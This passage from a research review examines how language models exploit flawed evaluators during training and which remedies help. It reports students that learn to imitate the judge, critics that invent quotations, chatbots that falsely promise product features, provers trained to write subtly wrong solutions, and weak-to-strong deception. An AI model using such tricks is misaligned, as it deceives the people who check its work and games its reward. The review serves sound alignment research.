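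A better judge doesn't guarantee a better student, because training may still find arguments that fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this with the math student described earlier, which improved at first and then learned to fool a frozen, weaker judge. In a second version, the same model also played the critic, limited to 50 to 150 words. The judge read the solution and the criticism and voted eight times. If six votes favored the solution, its author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

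The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how well the judge's verdicts match the gold labels. It is 1 when they all match and 0 when the two are unrelated. Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily during training, and the student learned to include text in its answers that imitated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its answers contained such text when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and the student didn't learn to do this.

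Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on gold labels reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of a gap of less than five points. After the peak, accuracy fell without a critic but stayed near its highest level with one. This difference matters more in practice than the higher peak, because a developer without gold labels can't tell when to stop training.

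With the same kind of critic, the verdicts of the weakened judge described earlier deteriorated much faster than the standard judge's had, though still more slowly than with no critic. Letting the student reply to the criticism helped. The weakened judge's verdicts then started out less accurate than the standard judge's but declined at a similar rate, and the student became nearly as accurate as it had with the standard judge. In preliminary tests, letting the student reply had not helped the standard judge.

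### When the critic misleads the judge

A critic that is rewarded for persuading the judge can also learn to mislead it. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem. If the judge rejects every answer, correct answers get no more reward than wrong ones, and the student learns nothing. Word limits prevented this, but they also leave little room to explain a subtle mistake.

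Instructions did not keep the critic honest. When one version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, it often did so early in training but rarely did by the end. It then behaved just like a critic whose prompt told it to find the strongest evidence against the solution. When the judge was weakened, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the student had misread the problem. The student's accuracy still benefited, perhaps because false objections counted against correct and incorrect answers about equally, while true objections counted only against incorrect ones.

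Kenton and colleagues also tried simpler changes to the judge's input. Reward hacking developed faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it was shown only one. Making the student write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the decline steeper. Critics that were not trained alongside the student did not help in preliminary tests.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a judge makes good use of criticism. They had stronger models solve programming problems and visual puzzles and weaker models judge the answers, without training any of them. In their version of consultancy, the solver chose its own answer and defended it. Debate added a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solver. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect answers equally, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They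 also looked at how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

| Solver and critic / judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
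| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic reduced the false positive rate by 7 to 10 points and left the false negative rate about the same. A simpler prompt for the judge halved this gain for the first pair, so its size depends partly on wording. Replacing the critic with a second advocate did not produce the same gain, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain it.

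The critics in the last two pairs were no better than their judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also stopped checking answers and instead summarized what the critic said. Both problems occurred in the same pairs, so five pairs are too few to tell which one mattered. But a developer could test for both before using a critic in training.

Criticism mattered far more than the exchange that followed. In the pairs where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge did benefit from a reply, perhaps because its critic had learned to bluff. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study had not been trained to win, and their mistakes were mostly missed errors rather than invented ones.

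A more capable critic may not be enough to keep evaluator errors from growing. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded directly for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

### Judging after the consequences

A person who rates advice right after receiving it has to guess how well it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*), in which evaluators rate advice after seeing its consequences. A language model simulates the consequences because waiting for real ones would be slow and sometimes harmful.

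In their main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot can see all of the products' features, and the customer has to ask. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacks a required feature, and otherwise

lowest price of a suitable product / price paid.

Suppose the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An honest chatbot makes no sale and leaves the customer with a utility of 0. A chatbot that falsely promises 8K resolution sells a television and leaves the customer with a utility of −1. If customers rate the chatbot at the end of the conversation, the deceived customer may well give the higher rating, because they still expect a suitable television. If they rate it after finding out what the television can do, the honest chatbot gets the higher rating.

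An immediate rating reflects the average utility under the customer's beliefs, which the chatbot can change. A hindsight rating reflects the average utility in a simulation that isn't given the chatbot's statements, so exaggerating the product's quality can't improve the simulated outcome of buying it.

Liang and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using a larger Llama model to simulate the customer and the outcomes. Satisfaction rose during training with both immediate and hindsight feedback, but true utility rose with hindsight feedback and fell below zero with immediate feedback. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. After deciding, participants rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers calculated the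 regret rate from those choices.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people better. The study is good evidence that people misjudge this kind of advice and correct their judgment once they know the result. It did not test whether training on people's own hindsight ratings would work, because the training feedback came from a model. Participants also chose from a few fixed questions and read prepared replies.

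The method depends on how well someone can predict or observe the consequences. In the shop, they only need to know whether a television has a certain feature. The effects of medical or career advice may take years to appear and may have many causes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture such cases.

The chatbot's claims don't affect errors in the simulation, but those errors can still matter. If the simulation wrongly treats one brand as always suitable, the chatbot can't make that error larger, but it can earn more reward by steering customers towards that brand. Stopping the simulation too early is another danger, because the benefits may come before the harms, as they did in Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations about smoking.

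### Rewarding answers that are easy to check

Evaluators make fewer mistakes when answers are easier to check, so a developer can reward the model for making its answers easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024) with a game between two models. A large model, the prover, solves grade-school math problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores the solutions.

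The game is designed to have two properties. Completeness means the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. In practice, Kirchner and colleagues could only approximate both.

In each training round, the verifier first learns from gold labels to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions by provers from all earlier rounds. The prover then trains against this verifier in one of two roles. A helpful prover earns reward for correct, convincing solutions, and a "sneaky" prover earns it for wrong, convincing ones. The next verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions, so its training data includes errors that the previous verifier missed.

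Verifiers became harder to fool over successive rounds of training. Those with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power could still be exploited until the fourth round, while no attack on verifiers ten times larger succeeded after the first round. But this improvement depended on the difference in size between verifier and prover. A verifier with only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust.

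A test of whether the solutions were also easier for people to judge used 75 contractors, who had up to 45 seconds per solution and gave 15,983 verdicts in total. Their accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose from round to round, and they needed less time to reach a correct verdict. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those of the starting model, although the prover had become much better at math.

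People did worse at checking solutions from a prover trained only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and the contractors became slower and less accurate as training went on. A model can therefore cause evaluators to make errors even when it isn't rewarded for their approval. Wen and colleagues' controls also rewarded correct answers but had a much smaller effect, possibly because they trained for less time or on different tasks.

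The method also produces a model, the sneaky prover, that is good at writing subtly wrong solutions. In a pilot study, ten people became less accurate at judging its solutions over successive rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may have contributed.

The main practical weakness of prover-verifier training is that both the verifier and the prover's reward depend on gold labels (known correct answers). Kirchner and colleagues hope that a prover trained to write clearly on labeled problems will also write clearly on unlabeled ones, but they did not test this.

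Training the prover to be clear also made it less accurate. According to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, it solved about 60% of the test problems, while the prover trained only for correctness solved about 80%. Their solution is to split the work between two models. The solver is trained only for correctness. The translator rewrites the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer.

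In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver reached 57.0% accuracy and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single prover that did both jobs. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of splitting the work, because the single prover could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people.

A translator that always keeps the solver's answer will also keep the wrong answers. In the theoretical version of the game, it gets a higher reward for making those convincing too. In the experiment, Kim and Lee changed the reward for cases where the solver was wrong, which again requires gold labels.

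### Penalizing known tricks

If developers know which habit earns undeserved reward, they can subtract something for it. Shapira and colleagues work out how much to subtract for agreeing with a user's mistake. Their aim is to stop training from making agreement more common than it was in the starting model, while changing the trained model as little as possible. With m₁ and m₀ as the averages of exp(βr) for agreeing and correcting answers, the penalty is

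λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if this is negative. If every agreeing answer scores 1.2 and every correcting answer 1, the penalty is 0.2, exactly enough to cancel the lead.

When scores vary, the right penalty depends on the optimization pressure, β. In the earlier example, nine in ten agreeing answers scored 0.41 higher than the correcting ones, and the tenth scored far lower. The right penalty is zero at β = 0.05, about 0.30 at β = 1 and about 0.38 at β = 5, so a penalty large enough for light training would be too small for heavier training.

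Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a mistaken belief. This penalty keeps the model's average agreement with those beliefs from rising, though agreement may still rise on some prompts. Neither penalty removes the agreement already present in the starting model.

Applying the penalty also requires detecting when an answer agrees with the user, which can be hard if the answer assumes a false premise without stating it. It requires detecting when the user is wrong as well, because the penalty applies only then. An automatic detector would be another evaluator with weaknesses the student could exploit. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a similar signal during best-of-N selection and found that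 sycophancy fell.

A fixed penalty can't cover a trick that appears later in training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads the student model's latest answers, looks for new signs of reward hacking and writes rules against them. A judge then applies the rules, and the system drops those that the student no longer breaks. This suits habits that are easy to recognize, such as imitating the judge. An error that looks like honest work to the language model would probably not lead to a new rule.

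### Describing the evaluator to the student

The remedies so far change the feedback or the circumstances in which evaluators give it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the flawed feedback and adds a description of its evaluator to each training prompt, for example that the evaluator tends to agree with the user. After training, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the student learns how answers depend on the evaluator and can then work out what a better one would want.

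In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model judged whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned s, the evaluator's suggestibility. During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, so accepting a wrong answer earned more reward in about half of the cases. In the final test, the prompt described an evaluator with a suggestibility of zero.

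| | No description | Mismatched descriptions | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's wrong answers accepted | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

The mismatched descriptions show that adding text to the prompt was not enough. However, results varied widely around the averages. The method worked in six of nine runs, but in the other three the model remained about as sycophantic as before training.

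A second experiment trained a model on political articles with a progressive or conservative slant. When the articles were labeled by slant during training and the model was given the label "UNBIASED" afterwards, 64.8% of its responses to paired questions were even-handed, compared with 49.8% without labels. The original model, without this training, scored 82.0% but refused to answer more often. The labels therefore only partly offset the damage from the biased articles. A model from the same family as the one that wrote the articles graded the responses, and no people took part.

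A developer has to know about an evaluator's weakness to describe it. Wen and colleagues' raters did not know which invented statistics had fooled them, so nobody could have labeled those cases correctly. A more general description, such as "a reader with three minutes", might still help, but Harris and colleagues did not test anything like it. The method also trains a model to adapt its behavior to whoever is grading it. Højmark and colleagues found that some models already do this, and strengthening the tendency could be risky if a model can detect that its real evaluator is not the ideal one described in the prompt.

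### Collecting fresh labels

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes iterated RLHF as a common way to keep the reward model up to date. This method repeats the whole process with people's judgments of the updated language model's answers, and it is slow and expensive.

Wolf and colleagues tested it over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter student. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human labelers and also measured quality. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions to the training data for much smaller reward models.

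Overoptimization declined from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives, presumably because a reward model trained only on the latest answers can stop detecting flaws in earlier ones. Restarting the student from its original state each round was the most reliable choice. Students that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

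The simulated labeler was right by definition, whereas fresh labels from people bring the reward model closer to what people approve.

In the three-answer example, fresh labels can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether the reward model or the evaluators overrate the wrong answer. Suppose evaluators would score a convincing wrong answer 0.9 and a correct one 1, but the first reward model mistakenly scores the wrong answer 1.2. At β = 5, the student is 65% accurate. Fresh labels correct the score, and a student retrained from its original state reaches 89%. Now suppose the evaluators would score the wrong answer 1.2, while the first reward model happens to score it 0.9. Fresh labels make the reward model match the evaluators more closely, and accuracy drops from 89% to 65%.

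If each round starts from the previous student and limits only the distance from that student, the pressure adds up across rounds, so five rounds at β = 2 have the same effect as one at β = 10. When evaluators give the convincing wrong answer a score of 1.2, accuracy would be 71% after the first round and 40% after the fifth, even though no single round looked extreme.

Experiments with model judges are consistent with this. In Zhou's experiment, a student model graded its own new answers in every round, and approval rose without any gain in accuracy. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes a similar result without training. When one model repeatedly judged another's output, the scores could keep rising while the quality fell.

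Fresh labels worked better when they were gold labels. In one of Kirchner and colleagues' comparisons, the prover was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, as in ordinary RLHF, but the verifier learned from gold labels on the prover's latest solutions. The prover's accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds. The solutions did not become noticeably easier for people to judge, although this result comes from the same flawed pilot study.

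None of these experiments followed human labelers through repeated rounds, so we don't know how quickly their errors would build up or whether they would learn to spot new kinds of misleading answers. A developer can reduce the risk by having evaluators with more time, better tools or a critic judge some of the new answers. Suppose ordinary evaluators give convincing wrong answers a score of 1.2, careful evaluators give them 0, and both give correct answers 1. If the reward model learns the average, correct answers score higher once careful evaluators supply more than a sixth of the labels. Careful evaluators could judge fewer answers overall by focusing on those the reward model scores highest, where convincing errors are most likely.

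## What this changes for experiments with fixed weak labels

In weak-to-strong experiments, a large model trained on a small model's labels becomes more accurate than the small model. This offers hope that a future model trained by people might also become more accurate than they are. That hope depends on the assumptions that the student already has much of the knowledge its supervisor lacks, that it learns the truth more easily than the supervisor's errors, and that human errors affect training as a small model's errors do.

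The argument can fail when people judge the student's own answers, because knowing the right answer doesn't help the student much if another answer gets more approval.

### Same accuracy, different errors

Even with fixed labels, the labels' accuracy alone doesn't determine how much a student gains. Burns and colleagues showed this with simple classifiers that answered science questions using features from a language model. The weak supervisors could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could copy any supervisor exactly, and it barely improved on them. The researchers then randomly flipped some gold labels until the set was only as accurate as a weak supervisor's labels. A student trained on this set became much more accurate than the labels.

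A third test added random flips to one weak classifier's labels. The student was about as accurate as the classifier had been before the flips, which suggests that it removed the random errors and kept the classifier's own.

They found similar differences on ordinary language tasks. For each task they made several sets of labels that matched a real weak model's accuracy. One set had its errors on the longest questions, another on the shortest, and others on the questions where a strong model trained on gold labels was least or most confident. The performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between sets. Students learned the errors on long questions especially fast.

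In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question, giving the weak model's verdict and asking the student what it thought. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. They also tried a training method that encourages the student to trust its own confident predictions over the labels. This method had reached a PGR of about 0.8 on the original tasks, but it averaged 0.05 in this test.

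In the main experiments, the supervisor's errors were hard to copy. Larger students agreed with them less often than smaller students did, even though all the students were trained to match the labels. They still learned some of the errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy at predicting ChatGPT preferences often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 points on that task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires gold labels.

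### The differences the researchers list

Burns and colleagues name two main differences between their setup and people supervising a superhuman model. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may copy human errors more easily than today's models copy a small model's errors. Today's models have also read human text about many of the test tasks, whereas superhuman knowledge may not appear in any text and may be harder to elicit. Both differences would make the published results too optimistic.

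They tested the second concern with images. AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labeled pictures to train a newer model that had been pretrained without labels. This student model reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for one trained on gold labels, so a student can outperform its supervisor even when its pretraining did not include the task.

Neither difference involves errors that change in response to the student. Their paper deals with that problem by assuming that whatever the weak labels bring out will either withstand optimization or need only a little of it. For later work, they suggest having third-graders supervise a strong model to see whether human supervisors give similar results.

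### Which errors a student inherits

Later work explains more of the variation between tasks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 language tasks. Students gained more when their mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy.

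The student trained on weak labels correctly answered 71.9% of the test questions that the supervisor got wrong but a copy of the student trained on gold labels got right. It repeated the supervisor's mistake on the rest. It also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the gold-trained copy got wrong, so it had learned something that gold-label training had not brought out.

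In the same study, model judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Among 130 language models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, so using a newer model as supervisor may not make the errors more independent.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for a simpler kind of student, one that can represent only certain patterns and learns them linearly. It inherits the part of the supervisor's error that fits those patterns and filters out the rest:

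student's error = error with perfect labels + inherited part of the supervisor's error.

In Li and Cai's example, the weak supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This would happen if the student had an error of 2 with perfect labels, the supervisor's error consisted of parts of size 1 and 4, and the student inherited only the smaller part in the first situation and only the larger part in the second. Li and Cai prove that unlabeled data can't always reveal which situation applies, but a limited number of gold labels can.

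Both papers take the labels as given. Filtering works in Li and Cai's model because some errors have a form that the student can't learn. This doesn't protect the student from an evaluator's false approvals, because the evaluator is approving answers that the student has just produced.

Methods for fixed labels have become very effective. *Trust Functions* compared students trained on its filtered labels with students trained on gold labels in eight general-knowledge experiments. The difference was too small to detect in five, and the filtered labels did better in one. In competition math, a teacher that solved about 4% of the problems helped raise a student's score from 18.9% to 26.6%, close to the 27.4% it reached with gold labels. These results remove much of the worry about a supervisor who is often wrong, as long as the supervisor's errors stay fixed.

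### Two supervisors who start at 75%

Suppose one supervisor labels 100 questions in advance and gets 75 right. A second supervisor judges a student's 100 answers, of which 50 are correct, 30 contain an obvious error and 20 contain a hidden one. The second supervisor approves 90% of the correct answers, all of the answers with hidden errors and none of those with obvious errors. That makes 5 + 20 = 25 mistakes, so the second supervisor is also right 75% of the time. Suppose also that the student could reach 90% accuracy with gold labels.

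The labeler remains 75% accurate throughout training. If the student recovers half of the gap, as GPT-4 typically did on Burns and colleagues' language tasks, it ends at 82.5%. For the student that trains on the evaluator's approval, the tilted distribution gives these results:

| Optimization pressure β | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's accuracy | 50% | 63% | 60% | 48% |
| Approval | 65% | 87% | 94% | 95% |
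| Evaluator's accuracy | 75% | 63% | 54% | 43% |
| Approval rate of correct answers minus that of wrong ones (J) | 0.50 | 0.07 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| PGR, using the evaluator's current accuracy | −1.67 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Share of the possible gain over the starting student | 0 | 0.32 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

PGR is misleading here. Between β = 2 and β = 5 the student gets worse, but PGR rises from 0 to 0.16 because the evaluator gets worse faster. The formula also compares two different skills, since judging 75% of someone's answers correctly isn't the same as answering 75% of the questions correctly. *Trust Functions* uses a better baseline, the student's accuracy before training. The last row of the table uses this baseline too, and it falls when the student's accuracy falls.

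The value of additional supervision also changes. Each new label from the fixed labeler has the same 75% chance of being right, so more labels still help average out its random errors. The evaluator's verdicts are informative at first, but by β = 2 they hardly distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. At higher β, the evaluator favors wrong answers on average, and collecting more verdicts only measures this mistaken preference more precisely.

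A different evaluator with the same starting accuracy can have the opposite effect. The evaluator in the earlier examples, who approved 90% of correct answers, 20% of obvious errors and 70% of hidden ones, was also right 75% of the time at first. At β = 5, the evaluator's accuracy rises to 82% and the student reaches 86%, which is better than the student trained on fixed labels.

Experiments confirm that the starting error rate is a poor guide to how training will turn out. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, one faulty checker for arithmetic accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one. Within about 50 training steps, it accepted nearly every wrong answer the student gave, and the student stopped improving. When the checker was changed to accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer, the range of accepted errors halved but the results got worse, probably because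 the student learned to shift its answers toward that side.

Another checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at the start meant almost all correct answers. The students still learned the task, and one of them switched to Chinese.

### What a responsive evaluator can do better

Fixed-label experiments probably overstate how well weak supervision works on tasks where a student can write convincing answers more easily than correct ones. They may understate it where people can investigate the answers. A labeler who can't solve a problem has to guess, but an evaluator can run the program, look up the citation or ask the student to explain a step. An evaluator who discovers a trick can also reject it from then on, whereas mistakes in fixed labels stay in the data.

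A supervisor can also respond to the student's answers without approving or rejecting them. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong student model writes several answers to each question, and a weak model comments on each one. A frozen copy of the strong model reads the comment, and the student learns to answer as that copy would, but without seeing the comment. The weak model doesn't have to know the right answer. A bad comment can still mislead the frozen copy, but the student isn't rewarded for answers the weak model praises.

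### Keeping people's labels fixed

Developers can avoid induced errors by not showing people the student's answers. People answer the questions themselves, and the student earns reward for matching their answers. Those answers may be wrong, but the student can't have caused the mistakes. This restores the conditions of the weak-to-strong experiments.

It works only for tasks that people can do unaided. People can label a photograph or answer a short science question, but few could write the large program they need the student for.

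A developer might instead collect labels for easy questions and hope that the student applies what it learns to hard ones. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess puzzles, using gold labels. Models trained on easy puzzles did well on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well, so the approach's success seems to depend on the subject.

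People can also compare stored answers once, before training. Their judgments then stay fixed, but a reward model trained on them can still misjudge new answers. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion, then tested the reward models on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. Even with a method designed to improve transfer, one reward model scored 0.33 points higher than its supervisor on its own dataset but 2.61 points lower on another.

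Those datasets existed in advance, and nobody had chosen their answers to fool the reward model. The loss could be larger on answers from a student trained against that model.

The labels must also come from outside the student. Some methods use the student's most common answer to a question as the label. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which only 37% of these labels were correct at first, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer rarely matched a wrong label. In a longer run from another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps as the labels changed along with the student, while the reward kept rising.

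### Can a student exploit fixed labels?

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a strong student may deceive a weak supervisor even when the labels are fixed. It defines weak-to-strong deception as behaving well in cases the supervisor understands and badly in cases only the student understands.

Researchers trained students on a weak model's labels to prefer harmless replies, and gave some a conflicting goal as well. In one version, an extra term pushed the student further towards the harmful reply whenever it already leaned that way. In another, the student also learned from 4,000 examples of helpfulness. The researchers then collected the cases that a student got right without the conflicting goal but wrong with it.

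The conflicting goal turns some right choices into wrong ones. The deception score is the share of these cases that the strong model knows and the weak model doesn't. A model counts as knowing a case if, after training on gold labels, it gives the right choice a probability of at least 75%. If there are 100 such cases and the strong model knows 35 that the weak model doesn't, the score is 0.35.

In the reward-model experiments, scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 model was the supervisor. The score rose with the gap in capability, faster than the share of all test cases that were within the strong model's knowledge but not the supervisor's. Passing the supervision through a medium-sized model lowered the score somewhat, but training only on labels that were both correct and confident did not.

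Yang and colleagues suggest that students work out what the supervisor doesn't know. A simpler explanation is that an unsure supervisor gives weak labels, which a competing goal can override most easily. The training formula for the version with the extra term supports this. Suppose the student gives the harmless reply a probability of just under 50%, and the weak model gives it q. The label pulls the student towards the harmless reply with a strength of q − 0.5, and the extra term pushes it the other way with a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The net push is therefore towards the harmful reply whenever q is below 0.75, which is also the researchers' cutoff for cases that the weak model doesn't know.

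This can't be the full explanation, because similar patterns appeared with other cutoffs and with the helpfulness data. But it could also explain why removing the uncertain labels failed, since without them nothing in those cases counteracts the conflicting goal.

The weak model never saw the students' answers, so these experiments don't measure induced errors. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern without a conflicting goal, but acknowledge that wrong labels could have caused it. A more direct test would give copies of a student different beliefs about what its supervisor knows and check whether their mistakes change with those beliefs. Højmark and colleagues' later experiments on beliefs about graders provide a method for this.

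### An experiment with a responsive labeler

One weak model could serve as both labeler and evaluator, so that only the way it supervises differs. Copies of the same student would train on the same questions with the same algorithm, but with different rewards:

| Condition | An answer earns reward if |
|---|---|
| Fixed labels | it matches the answer that the weak model wrote before training |
| Current verdicts | the weak model approves it |
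| Matched noise | it is correct, except that some rewards are flipped at random |
| Active evaluator | the weak model approves it after running tests or asking questions |
| Gold labels | it is correct |

In the matched-noise condition, the flips would match the false positive and false negative rates measured at the same point under current verdicts. Both students would receive equally unreliable rewards, but only the student trained on current verdicts could learn which wrong answers the weak model approves. The gold-label condition would show how much harder it becomes to spot mistakes simply because the student improves.

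The task needs answers with explanations or programs, and it should leave room for improvement. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* adjusted the difficulty until students started at about 20% accuracy and reached 90% with an accurate checker. Here, the difficulty should also make the weak model about 75% accurate both at answering questions and at judging the starting student's answers. Adding random errors to the better skill would be an easier way to match the two accuracies, but it would bias the comparison, because students overcome random errors more easily than other kinds.

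An unchanged copy of the weak model would judge every student's answers at regular intervals. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the student's own answers at the start and end of training, along with the student's true accuracy. The false positive rate should also be calculated separately for questions that the student gets wrong both before and after training.

With 400 wrong answers at each point, the change would be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. A student with 90% accuracy would need to answer 4,000 test questions to give that many wrong answers. Performance gap recovered (PGR) would be a poor main result because small performance gaps can produce extreme values, such as the 1,537% and −1,315% that Le and colleagues obtained.

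Experiments should run each condition with several amounts of supervision and several student sizes. If the weak model's errors are induced, its false positive rate should rise more under current verdicts than under matched noise or gold labels, and extra verdicts should eventually stop helping or do harm. If investigation makes up for this, the active evaluator's student should do at least as well as the student trained on fixed labels. The experiments need repeated runs, because Zhou's Gemma experiment showed the effect in only three of five. They should also use models from several families, because 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used a Qwen model.

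People would then judge answers from all the students without knowing which student wrote them, and a separate group would answer the questions unaided. This would show whether errors learned from a model also mislead people, and how accurate people's own fixed labels would have been. To measure what a student learns directly from people, the experiment would also need people to supply the verdicts in at least one training condition, over several rounds, with gold labels used only for measurement.
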